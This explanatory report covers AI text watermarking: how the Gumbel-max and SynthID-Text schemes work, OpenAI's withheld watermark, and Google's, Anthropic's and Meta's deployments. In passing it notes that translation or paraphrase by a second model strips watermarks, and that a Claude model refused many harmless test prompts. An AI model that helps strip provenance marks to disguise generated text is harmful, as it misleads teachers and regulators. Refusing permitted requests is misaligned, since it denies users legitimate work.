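# Do AI labs watermark their text? OpenAI's withheld tool and what other labs have deployed

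## How a text watermark works and what it takes to deploy one

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, and it adds no labels or hidden characters to the text. Anyone who holds the secret key, the number that determines the pattern, can run a detector program on a passage to estimate how likely it is that the model helped write it.

Much of the current practice goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who joined OpenAI on leave in 2022. In November of that year, he gave the first public account of the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He thought it might expose AI-written student essays and mass-produced propaganda. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a working prototype, but OpenAI never put the scheme into a product. Google added a closely related scheme, SynthID-Text,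 to its Gemini chatbot. In August 2026, Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models with a version of Google's method, because EU law now requires AI providers to mark what their systems generate. The Aaronson–Kirchner scheme is the easiest to follow by hand.

### Replacing the random numbers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This process, called next-token sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

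Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" as an example. "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Grey" and "overcast" are both likely and would suit the reader about equally well, so the model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark keeps the probabilities the same but changes the source of the random number. The software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, a fixed calculation whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The same key and tokens always give the same output, so the key holder can later recompute the numbers from the text alone.

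In the Aaronson–Kirchner scheme, usually called the Gumbel-max watermark, the function gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the token's probability, the software writes the token with the largest value of r^(1/p). Suppose that "grey" has p = 0.6 and "overcast" has p = 0.4, and that the key and the preceding words happen to give them r = 0.5 and r = 0.7:

- grey: 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315
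- overcast: 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410

So the software writes "overcast", the less likely word. After a different run of words the r values would differ, and "grey" might win.

Over many contexts, "grey" is chosen exactly 60% of the time. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest (−ln r)/p. If r is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The token probabilities already sum to 1, so each token is chosen with probability p. The scheme is called "distortion-free" because, averaged over keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's variant of the scheme, sets out the formal version of this argument.

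"Averaged over keys" matters because a deployed system holds its key fixed, and with one key and one prompt the basic scheme produces the same answer every time. If a run of tokens recurs within an answer, the r values recur too, and the text can fall into a loop. Developers can work around this, for example by switching the watermark off wherever a context repeats or by alternating at random between two keys, but they lose some of the signal.

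### Adding up the evidence

The detector needs the key and the passage, but not the prompt or the model. For each token, it recomputes r and adds −ln(1 − r) to a running score. The "overcast" above contributes 1.20; "grey" would have contributed 0.69. In unmarked text, r is as likely to be low as high, and the average contribution is exactly 1 per token. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r, which raises the average.

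To decide how far above 1 per token a passage must score to be flagged, the detector's operator chooses a false positive rate (the share of unmarked passages that the detector wrongly flags). The score of unmarked text follows a known curve, the gamma distribution, so the operator can calculate the threshold for that rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234 for a passage of 200 tokens and about 68 for one of 50. Marked text that averages 1.3 per token scores 260 at 200 tokens, which is above the threshold, but 65 at 50 tokens, which is just below it. Individual passages vary around these averages, so the detector would still catch a fair number of the short ones. The average score for this text reaches the threshold at around 70 tokens.

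This is because the surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, while the random variation in an unmarked text's score grows only with the square root of the length.

A false positive rate of 1% is also lenient. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, doubted that it would be strict enough for spam filtering or education. A university that ran 10,000 honest essays through such a detector would accuse about 100 students. Hong, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Signature filtering*, give one in 10,000 as the typical setting. At that rate, the threshold for 200 tokens rises to about 257, which the marked passage barely exceeds at 260. The threshold for 50 tokens is about 81, and a marked passage of that length would fall well short of it.

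### Entropy, or how much there is to choose

The figure of 1.3 depends on what the model is writing. When one token has a probability near 1, the model picks it whatever its r value is, and it adds no more to the score on average than a token in unmarked text. A 60/40 choice like the one between "grey" and "overcast" adds about 1.49 on average. Entropy measures how open a choice is, and Sander and colleagues show that the expected score exceeds the number of tokens by at least 0.645 times the total entropy of the passage, measured with natural logarithms. A passage averages roughly 1.3 per token if six tokens in ten are 60/40 choices and the other four are forced.

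Aaronson said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with one over the square of the average entropy, but only logarithmically with the confidence required. In the example above, if the average score falls from 1.3 to 1.15, which halves the surplus over 1, the break-even length at a 1% false positive rate rises from about 70 tokens to about 260.

This is why some kinds of writing can hardly carry a watermark. A model listing the first 200 prime numbers has no choice except perhaps in the spacing, and "2 + 2 =" has only one good continuation. Code often breaks if a different term is substituted, though its comments leave some room for a watermark. When a model proofreads a draft, nearly all the words are the writer's, so the watermark can go only in the corrections.

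Measurements support this for code. Hong and colleagues ran the Gumbel-max detector on 200-token passages from a small open model at a low "temperature", a setting that makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often. The detector caught 61% of ordinary web text and 31% of Python code, with almost no false alarms. The evidence on mathematics is mixed. In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) measured lower entropy in both code and grade-school mathematics than in news-style prose. Yet when they tested SynthID-Text, a watermarked passage outscored a human-written one 94% of the time for prose, 67% for code and 98% for mathematics. The signal in mathematics may have come from the explanatory text in worked solutions to word problems, which a bare calculation would lack.

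Text tends to become harder to watermark as AI models improve. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, where they note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that training on human ratings can narrow the choices further.

Editing also weakens the signal, but gradually. Aaronson's prototype computed r from sequences of five tokens, so changing one word spoils at most the five sequences that contain it and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Shorter sequences would survive heavier editing but would make the favoured word combinations easier to notice. But a student who asks for an essay in French and runs it through a translation program ends up with none of the original sequences. Aaronson knew of no defence against this, or against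 a second model that paraphrases the first one's output.

### Classifiers and metadata

The AI-detection software that schools buy, which people often confuse with watermark detectors, classifies text as human or machine-written by its style and uses no key. These classifiers have the advantage that anyone can try them on any model's output without the developer's help, but their error rates come from tests on sample texts and may not hold for others. Dathathri and colleagues point to poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of text and higher false positive rates for some groups, such as non-native speakers. They also expect the stylistic gap between people and models to shrink. A watermark detector's false positive rate follows from the arithmetic above and doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

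A lab's detector finds only that lab's watermark. If Claude's detector finds nothing, a person or another company's model may have written the text, or Claude may have written too little for the watermark to be detectable.

Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file. Anthropic adds such records to images that Claude produces, using an industry standard called C2PA. The record is separate from the content itself, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chat window. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, because such text cannot carry metadata, and requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens.

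Instead of watermarking, a lab could keep a searchable copy of everything its model writes. Aaronson considered this for OpenAI but saw a privacy problem, since confirming whether the model wrote a given text might reveal how other customers use it. Looking up a text also cannot distinguish a passage that only the model would have written from one that anyone might have written, such as a list of primes.

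### From a scheme to a deployment

Watermarking adds little computing time. Sander and colleagues measured the extra time per token at 0.3% or less for Meta's scheme and about 1% or less for SynthID-Text. Fitting a watermark into a production system takes more care, because many systems gain speed by letting a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Dathathri and colleagues worked out two ways of combining this with a watermark. One preserves the watermark's signal but may slow generation, while the other keeps the speed gain but may make the watermark harder to detect.

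Even so, a statement that a lab "watermarks its text" leaves four questions open:

1. Is the mark switched on in a product that people use?
2. Which models and which places does it cover?
3. Who may use the detector?
4. Has anyone outside the lab confirmed that the mark is there?

The question of whether a lab's products use a watermark has to come before the question of how well it works. OpenAI's prototype worked in tests, but no ChatGPT user ever received text marked with it. A research paper or public code release doesn't prove that a company's products use a watermark either. How much of a lab's text is marked is a separate question, because a lab can mark text from new models but not old ones, or in only one region. Anthropic started with new models and applied the mark worldwide, saying it had no durable way yet to limit it by region.

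Keeping the key secret limits who can use the detector. If a lab published the key, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also edit a text until the detector stopped flagging it, or forge a watermarked text and blame the lab's model for it. In 2023 Aaronson did not know how to build a version with one key for marking and a separate public key for checking. Labs therefore tend to run the detector as a service and decide who can use it. Anthropic gives access to regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, among others, and to selected business customers, but not to the general public.

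That means outsiders mostly have to take the lab's word. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of police asking OpenAI whether its model wrote a letter linked to terrorism. If OpenAI said no, he asked, how would the police know it had really checked?

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for a watermark in Claude's text without a key or a detector. He started from a published test that makes a model copy a sentence ending in a chosen run of digits and then pick one of four words. With a keyed watermark, the same digits should shift the choice in the same direction however the sentence begins. None of ten initial set-ups showed this on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. This is weak evidence against a watermark, because watermarking software that skips contexts already present in the prompt would leave the tested word unmarked. A redesigned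 test found a shift on Fable and none on two unmarked Claude models. However, 44% of the Fable requests ended in refusals, spread unevenly across the digits, which made the result inconclusive under the rules fixed beforehand.

The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed those two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. On the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5 now showed a tilt matching Fable's, with no refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed none, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. He thinks a keyed watermark is the most plausible explanation for the tilt and has asked Anthropic for access to the detector.

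## OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and withheld watermark, 2022 to 2024

Aaronson worked out his scheme in the autumn of 2022, a few months into his leave at OpenAI, and Kirchner soon had it running. In the November lecture, Aaronson told students at the University of Texas that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, and that a detector could in principle identify which parts of a long document had come from GPT. He hoped that OpenAI would build the watermark into future GPT releases. OpenAI did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, and then only for the EU.

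ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and teachers soon wanted a way to recognise essays it had written. Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, released a classifier called GPTZero. So many teachers tried it that its server apparently crashed, Aaronson recalled on AXRP. OpenAI already had its watermark prototype, but it released a classifier instead.

### The 2023 classifier

OpenAI released the classifier free online on 31 January 2023. O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, described the launch as an attempt to shed ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". OpenAI had built the classifier by training a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and the other by an AI model from OpenAI or another organisation. Aaronson and Kirchner co-wrote the announcement with two others.

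OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a deliberately difficult set of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, a school that checked 1,000 equally difficult essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot, would have caught 26 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 81 essays by honest students. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, worse in languages other than English, unreliable on code and sometimes confidently wrong. The company told people not to use the result as their main basis for a decision.

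In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) explained why it had released the classifier. Educators and others had been asking how to detect AI text, and the tools available at the time came without a clear account of their errors. OpenAI wanted to offer an imperfect tool and state its limits clearly, but users still relied on it for serious decisions. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy, and added in the case study that it was also concerned about this reliance. It concluded that people may ignore a detector's stated limits.

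Aaronson had a more basic objection to classifiers. Developers train language models to predict what a person would write, so he expected any given classifier to become less accurate as the models improved. He thought its makers would have to keep improving it just to maintain its accuracy, a problem that watermarking avoids.

### What OpenAI promised the White House

The day after OpenAI withdrew the classifier, the White House published voluntary commitments by AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. Several news reports described these as a promise to watermark everything. DW's *AI* reported that the companies had agreed to mark "text, images, audio and videos", though the same article quoted a White House official saying the pledge applied to audio and visual content. CJR, Columbia University's journalism review, later quoted a looser summary, which said users would know "when content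 is AI generated" without specifying the medium.

In the fifth item of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to develop ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, by watermarking, provenance data or both, and to build tools that check whether a piece of content came from their own systems. The item does not mention written text. Even for images and sound, it covers only publicly available systems that are more powerful than those of mid-2023 and that a company introduces after developing its watermark.

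OpenAI therefore broke no promise to the White House by withholding its text watermark, but it had raised expectations. In June 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the EU commissioner Thierry Breton in San Francisco. Dawn (2023) quoted a video clip of the visit in which Altman said he "would love to show" OpenAI's work on watermarks "very soon".

### The Wall Street Journal's report

Citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark and a detector for it. Staff had argued for roughly two years about whether to release them. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the system had been ready for about a year, and one source said releasing it was a matter of "pressing a button". The system did not affect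 the quality of ChatGPT's writing and was 99.9% effective given enough text.

It is unclear whether that last figure is the share of watermarked passages that the detector catches or the confidence with which it flags one, and none of the retellings gives a passage length or a false positive rate. Aaronson had used the same number loosely in 2023, when he spoke of detecting the watermark with, "let's say", 99.9% confidence. A scheme of this kind can still plausibly reach such a figure on long, ordinary prose. The classifier's 26% came from a set of difficult texts, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

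The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This is probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would "use ChatGPT less" if OpenAI introduced watermarks and a competitor had none.

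News reports changed this last result. BGR reported that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, and The Decoder wrote that nearly a third "would be put off by a text detector". Neither mentioned the rival. The users had said that they would use ChatGPT less, which might mean giving it up or taking a few tasks elsewhere. They were also asked about OpenAI acting alone, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted if every large lab had introduced a watermark at once.

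The two surveys are also compatible. Members of the public could favour detection in general without giving anything up, while ChatGPT users were considering a mark on their own text. In April 2023, the detectors that users had heard of were mostly classifiers, including OpenAI's own, so their fear of false accusations was reasonable and may have had little to do with watermarks.

According to the Journal, OpenAI's staff had also discussed giving the detector directly to educators, or to companies that help schools identify plagiarism and AI-written work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* reports that supporters argued the detector would help teachers a lot. Others worried that if too many people had access, somebody would work out the technique. In early June 2024, OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the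 autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one it risked its "credibility as responsible actors".

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI confirmed the watermark's existence on the day of the Journal's report, in an update to its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company described the method as highly accurate and said it was still considering whether to use it. It said it was cautious because the watermark was easy for bad actors to get around and might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and because even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. OpenAI had prioritised audio and images, which it considered the greater risk, and was looking into signed metadata for text.

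OpenAI found that the watermark survived local changes, including some paraphrasing, but not wholesale ones, such as translation or rewriting by another AI model. Aaronson had acknowledged the same weakness in 2022, and it is little disputed. How much it matters depends on the use. Someone running a propaganda campaign has a strong reason to remove a watermark and can automate the removal, or can use a model that never had one. For that use, the weakness is a nearly decisive objection to watermarking.

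The watermark would survive if a student changed only a few words of a generated essay, but some students would learn to remove it, especially once schools began to check. Nobody in this dispute has published an estimate of how many, and the tool's value to teachers depends heavily on that number. Students can evade classifiers too. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own admissions essays in more literary language, and the share that seven detectors caught fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

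OpenAI also applied a different standard to images. In the case study, it wrote that even unsophisticated users can strip an image's metadata by taking a screenshot, yet early in 2024 it began adding such metadata to every image made with DALL·E 3, its image generator. Easy removal evidently did not stop OpenAI from using a mark it otherwise wanted. One relevant difference is that a person can see that an image carries metadata and delete it, whereas a text watermark may expose someone who doesn't know it is there.

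OpenAI's stated concern was that its watermark could expose non-native writers who had used AI legitimately. Gizmodo wrote that the tool might be biased against non-native speakers, "as we've seen with other AI detectors". This conflated OpenAI's concern with a different problem, which is that classifiers can wrongly flag non-native writers who used no AI at all.

Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors for AI-written text on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. The likely cause was low perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict the words unusually well, as it can with machine-written text. The false positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell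 to 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57% after ChatGPT simplified them. However, the samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Later results are much more mixed. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used a newer model and again found lower perplexity in the TOEFL essays than in the American ones. In Czech, however, non-native essays had higher perplexity than native ones, because grammatical errors made the words harder to predict. None of the three kinds of detector they tried, one of them commercial, was systematically biased against non-native writers. The simplest detector did far worse with an unfamiliar genre, wrongly flagging about 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, compared with 9% of the non-native essays.

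The choice of detector can matter even more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing by a native speaker. On the manuscripts that predate ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%, although the author and the content were the same. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native speakers, but it shows that many of these detectors respond to style.

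Some commercial classifiers do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and a newer rival, Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT, if only the verdict "AI" is counted and "mixed" is ignored. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, told Liang and colleagues that its tool showed a significant bias against non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Turnitin was describing its own product, though its claim fits the general weakness of detectors on short texts. So the 61% figure, while a fair warning about the detectors of early 2023, is a poor estimate for the best ones now.

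A watermark detector ignores style, so it poses no extra risk of false accusation to non-native writers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed their scheme to make false positives improbable whatever a person's writing habits, and gave non-native speakers as an example of people whom other detectors put at risk. Liang and colleagues themselves recommended watermarking as one alternative to perplexity.

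Watermarks can work unevenly across languages. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) includes a test of SynthID, Google's scheme, on a chat version of the open model Gemma. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 61% of marked text on average but only 43% in the worst language. Speakers of that language would escape detection more often, which is unfair but is a different problem from false accusation.

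Greater accuracy does not relieve OpenAI's worry, because even a correct detection can stigmatize legitimate use. A researcher might write a paper in halting English and ask ChatGPT to rewrite it. The ideas are hers, and her journal may allow the help. But if the detector correctly finds the watermark, a reviewer who takes it as proof of cheating will think less of the paper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that some OpenAI employees had this concern because people who are less proficient in English often rely on such tools and would bear more of the stigma. OpenAI said that its research pointed to a disproportionate effect on some groups but gave no figures.

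Combined with easy removal, this makes a stronger case for withholding the watermark than either point does alone. Most people with something to hide will remove the watermark, and it will still catch many who saw no reason to hide anything. But withholding it didn't spare non-native writers from suspicion, because teachers kept using classifiers, some of which flagged work by people who had used no AI. Schools and journals could also reduce the stigma by saying plainly what help they allow, and OpenAI could have limited who ran the detector.

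**Total false positives.** Any detector will wrongly flag many texts if it runs enough checks, but OpenAI could have reduced the total by setting a stricter false positive rate and restricting access. It had just restricted access to an image detector. In May 2024 it invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply to test its DALL·E 3 classifier, which in internal tests wrongly flagged up to about 0.5% of images that no AI had made. OpenAI could have run a similar trial for text, so this reason counts more against a public detector than against a watermark.

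OpenAI's decision to put audio and images first was consistent with the White House commitments, and a convincing fake video may well do more harm than a fake essay. Those reasons explain where OpenAI assigned its engineers, but not why it withheld the text watermark, if the Wall Street Journal's source was right that it was ready to release.

Metadata is a weak substitute for a watermark. OpenAI liked it because a cryptographic signature yields no false positives, and said that its research on metadata for text was at an early stage. But a student who copies an essay out of the chat window loses the signature, so metadata is even easier to circumvent than a watermark. It would suit a writer who wants to prove where a text came from.

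### The commercial motive

OpenAI's update doesn't mention losing customers, but that concern was prominent in the Journal's report. CJR quotes the report's description of employees torn between OpenAI's professed belief in transparency and "their desire to attract and retain users". Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that OpenAI's leadership decided against deployment and worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a model without a watermark.

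Aaronson's account is better evidence than an outsider's guess because he worked on the project, though he also invented the scheme and had wanted OpenAI to use it. His account and the user survey make it likely that commercial risk was a major factor in the decision. OpenAI's other reasons may still have been sincere. Months before the Journal's report, the company warned in the Partnership on AI case study that provenance tools could create false confidence, and its experience with the classifier gave it grounds to think so.

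Willison defended the decision partly on commercial grounds. He argued that several companies now offered highly capable models, so a determined cheat would use one without a watermark, and OpenAI would lose business without stopping the cheating. This is a good argument against expecting much from one company acting alone, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Many students would use whatever chatbot they already had, and by May 2024 Google had said that it was watermarking text in its Gemini app, so OpenAI would not have been the first to take the risk.

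Competition from rivals that don't watermark their text would be much less of a concern if a law required all of them to do so. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but the state's lawmakers exempted text and required watermarks only for audiovisual content.

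## Google's text watermark and Meta's image and video watermarks

Google began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024, three months before the Journal's report about OpenAI. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), announced this as an extension of SynthID, its existing watermark for images and audio. Dathathri and colleagues published the technical details of SynthID-Text in *Nature* that October.

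### A knockout tournament between words

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four in Google's experiments) to produce a seed. The seed determines one function for each round, and each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value advances, and the software breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them using the next round's function, repeating this until one candidate is left, which it adds to the text.

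Take "The weather today was cold and…" again, with "grey" at 60% and "overcast" at 40%. A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates, and the same word can come up more than once. Suppose the software draws grey, overcast, grey and grey, and both functions happen to give "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0:

- Round 1, first pair: overcast (1) beats grey (0).
- Round 1, second pair: grey meets grey, so grey goes through.
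- Round 2: overcast (1) beats grey (0).

The software writes "overcast".

This doesn't distort the model's choices on average, as a single round between two candidates shows. If the function gives "grey" the higher value, the software writes "grey" unless both draws are "overcast", so "grey" wins 84% of the time. If the function gives "overcast" the higher value, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", which happens 36% of the time. These two cases are equally likely, so the average is 60%. If the function gives both words the same value, "grey" keeps its 60%. Dathathri and colleagues show that this also holds for longer tournaments, as long as each match has exactly two competitors. Larger matches leave a stronger watermark but distort the probabilities. Google uses the two-competitor version in Gemini.

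The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for each token in a passage and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For marked text made up of 60/40 choices, the average is 0.62 in the first round and about 0.61 in the second. It falls because each round leaves the model less freedom of choice. In the earlier 200-token example, six tokens in ten were 60/40 choices and the rest were forced. Two rounds would give that passage an average of about 0.568, just above the 0.558 needed for a 1% false positive rate.

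Each additional round gives more evidence, but less than the one before. Google used 30 rounds in most of its experiments. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require more than a billion candidates for every token. Instead, the software can calculate how each round shifts the probabilities and then draw one token, as Sander and colleagues describe.

For most of its experiments, Google replaced the plain average with a detector trained on marked and unmarked text, which estimates the probability that a passage carries the watermark. This detector catches more marked text, but Sander and colleagues, who work on Meta's rival scheme, object that it has no guaranteed false positive rate and that its estimates depend on the kind of text it was trained on. If they are right, this version of the detector loses part of the advantage that watermarks have over classifiers. Google can also set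 the detector to give no verdict on doubtful passages, which keeps its error rates low.

### The test on 20 million Gemini responses

Before the full launch, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues then compared how users rated about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

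These rates are shares of the ratings users gave, and most people don't rate most answers, so the effective sample is smaller than 20 million. Even so, this is strong evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini noticeably worse. But thumbs-up ratings can't measure variety, because someone who sees one good answer can't tell whether a second request would have produced a similar one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration somewhat reduces the diversity between responses.

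They also ran a smaller test and published its data. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Google's open model Gemma 7B gave to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The paper openly describes the scheme's limits. Like Aaronson's watermark, it weakens when someone edits or paraphrases the text, although paraphrasing by another model usually changes the text a good deal. Attackers may be able to learn enough about the pattern to remove or forge it. It is also hard to impose the watermark on people who run open models on their own computers.

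### Which Gemini text carries the watermark, and who can check

In October 2024 Google also released code for SynthID-Text. The Decoder reported that it was available on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The code lets developers watermark the output of models they run themselves, using their own keys. It can't detect Gemini's watermark, because Google keeps Gemini's key secret.

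Google's coverage of its own products has grown since 2024, but its public statements don't make the full extent clear. The 2024 announcement covered the Gemini app and website. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page now says Google embeds SynthID marks across its consumer AI products and lists text among the media it can mark. It is unclear from the page whether the watermark also covers the API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their products.

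A European game developer asked Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, because EU law lets a business rely on its model provider's watermark. Someone replying on Google's behalf first said that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. In August 2026, after checking with the team, the same person corrected this and said that text from the API does carry SynthID, as does text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools. When others asked for documentation, a later reply referred them to Google Cloud's transparency pages and added that Google does not publish activation dates for each model. The correction is probably right, since it followed an internal check, but a forum reply is weak evidence for a compliance file.

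According to the same thread, Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. In 2025 it announced a detection portal for text, images, audio and video, open at first to selected testers, according to ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content*. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced the portal's wider launch in October 2026. The portal now accepts 20 file formats, all for images, video or audio, which Rijo (2026) lists in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The checking tool in the Gemini app also accepts only images, video and audio. Google Cloud is developing text support for a separate detection service, now in private preview for images, but has given no release date.

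A teacher can upload a suspicious photograph and learn whether Google's AI made it, but can't do the same with an essay. Google has been watermarking text for longer than any other large lab, yet the public still has almost no direct use for the watermark.

### Outside tests for hidden watermarks

Without the key, outsiders can still look for side effects of a watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, designed three tests that need only ordinary access to a model:

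- **Keyed preferences.** This is the test that Desyatirikov later adapted for Claude, which checks whether a run of digits consistently shifts the model's choice among four words.
- **Repeated answers.** Some schemes cycle through a fixed list of random numbers, so a model that gets the same prompt often enough starts to repeat itself word for word. The researchers asked for 1,000 continuations of an open-ended story prompt and counted the distinct ones.
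- **Switching off.** Some schemes stop marking when a context has already appeared. The test compares how often the model picks one of two fruits in a fresh context and in a repeated one.

On open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves, the three tests usually identified the type of watermark correctly and seldom raised a false alarm. The most expensive test cost less than $3 a run. The researchers then ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their APIs and found no sign of a watermark. That fits what the companies had said at the time, although all three tests could have missed a watermark that works in a new way.

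After Google released SynthID-Text, Gloaguen and colleagues confirmed that their first test could detect it on an open Gemma model. They did not detect it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which again matched Google's statements. If the forum correction is right, Google must have extended the watermark to the API later. The researchers did not test the Gemini website, where Google said the watermark was on, because that would have required collecting thousands of answers by hand.

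Nobody appears to have published such a test of the Gemini app since. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) evaluates the open-source version on a Gemma model instead, because Gemini does not give outsiders the detection scores. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a third party to check individual texts without the key, using a stand-in model to amplify traces of the watermark. The strongest evidence for Gemini's text watermark is therefore still Google's own *Nature* paper, a detailed account of a live system. There is little reason to doubt the paper, but it can't show whether a given model carries the watermark today.

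### Meta's research releases and Content Seal

Meta has published watermarks for several types of media and uses one on the images its AI makes. Stable Signature, which its researchers introduced in 2023 with colleagues in France, builds the mark into the image generator. Many generators first produce a compressed description of a picture, which a network called a decoder turns into pixels. The researchers trained a second network, the extractor, to read a hidden string of bits from an image even after cropping or compression. They then adjusted the decoder until the extractor could read one chosen string from every picture the decoder produced, and used a separate penalty to keep the pictures looking the same.

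The decoder's weights produce the watermark, so a person who downloads the generator would have to retrain or replace the decoder to remove it, rather than just delete a line of code.

To check an image, the extractor reads bits from it and compares them with the chosen string. Suppose the string has 48 bits and each bit read from an unmarked image has an even chance of matching. On average 24 will match, and the probability that 41 or more match is about one in three million. A detector that requires 41 matches can therefore tolerate up to seven damaged bits in a marked image and still very rarely flag an unmarked one.

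Video Seal works on finished video, whatever camera or model produced it. One neural network hides bits in the frames by making faint changes, and another reads them back. Meta trained the two together and damaged the frames in between, such as by cropping them or compressing them as a video platform would, so that the first network learned to make changes that survive. The system can reuse one frame's pattern on the next few frames to save computing time, and it combines evidence from many frames when it reads the bits. The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024) reported that Meta released Video Seal as open source that December.

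Both were research releases that other companies could build into their software, whereas Meta already uses Content Seal in its own products. Meta (2026) announced on 7 July that every image generated in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai carries this invisible watermark. It launched the watermark alongside Muse Image, its new image generator, and a preview of a web page where anyone can check a picture. According to NoypiGeeks, a technology news site, the system works only on images that Muse Image made or changed, and Meta plans to add AI-generated video later.

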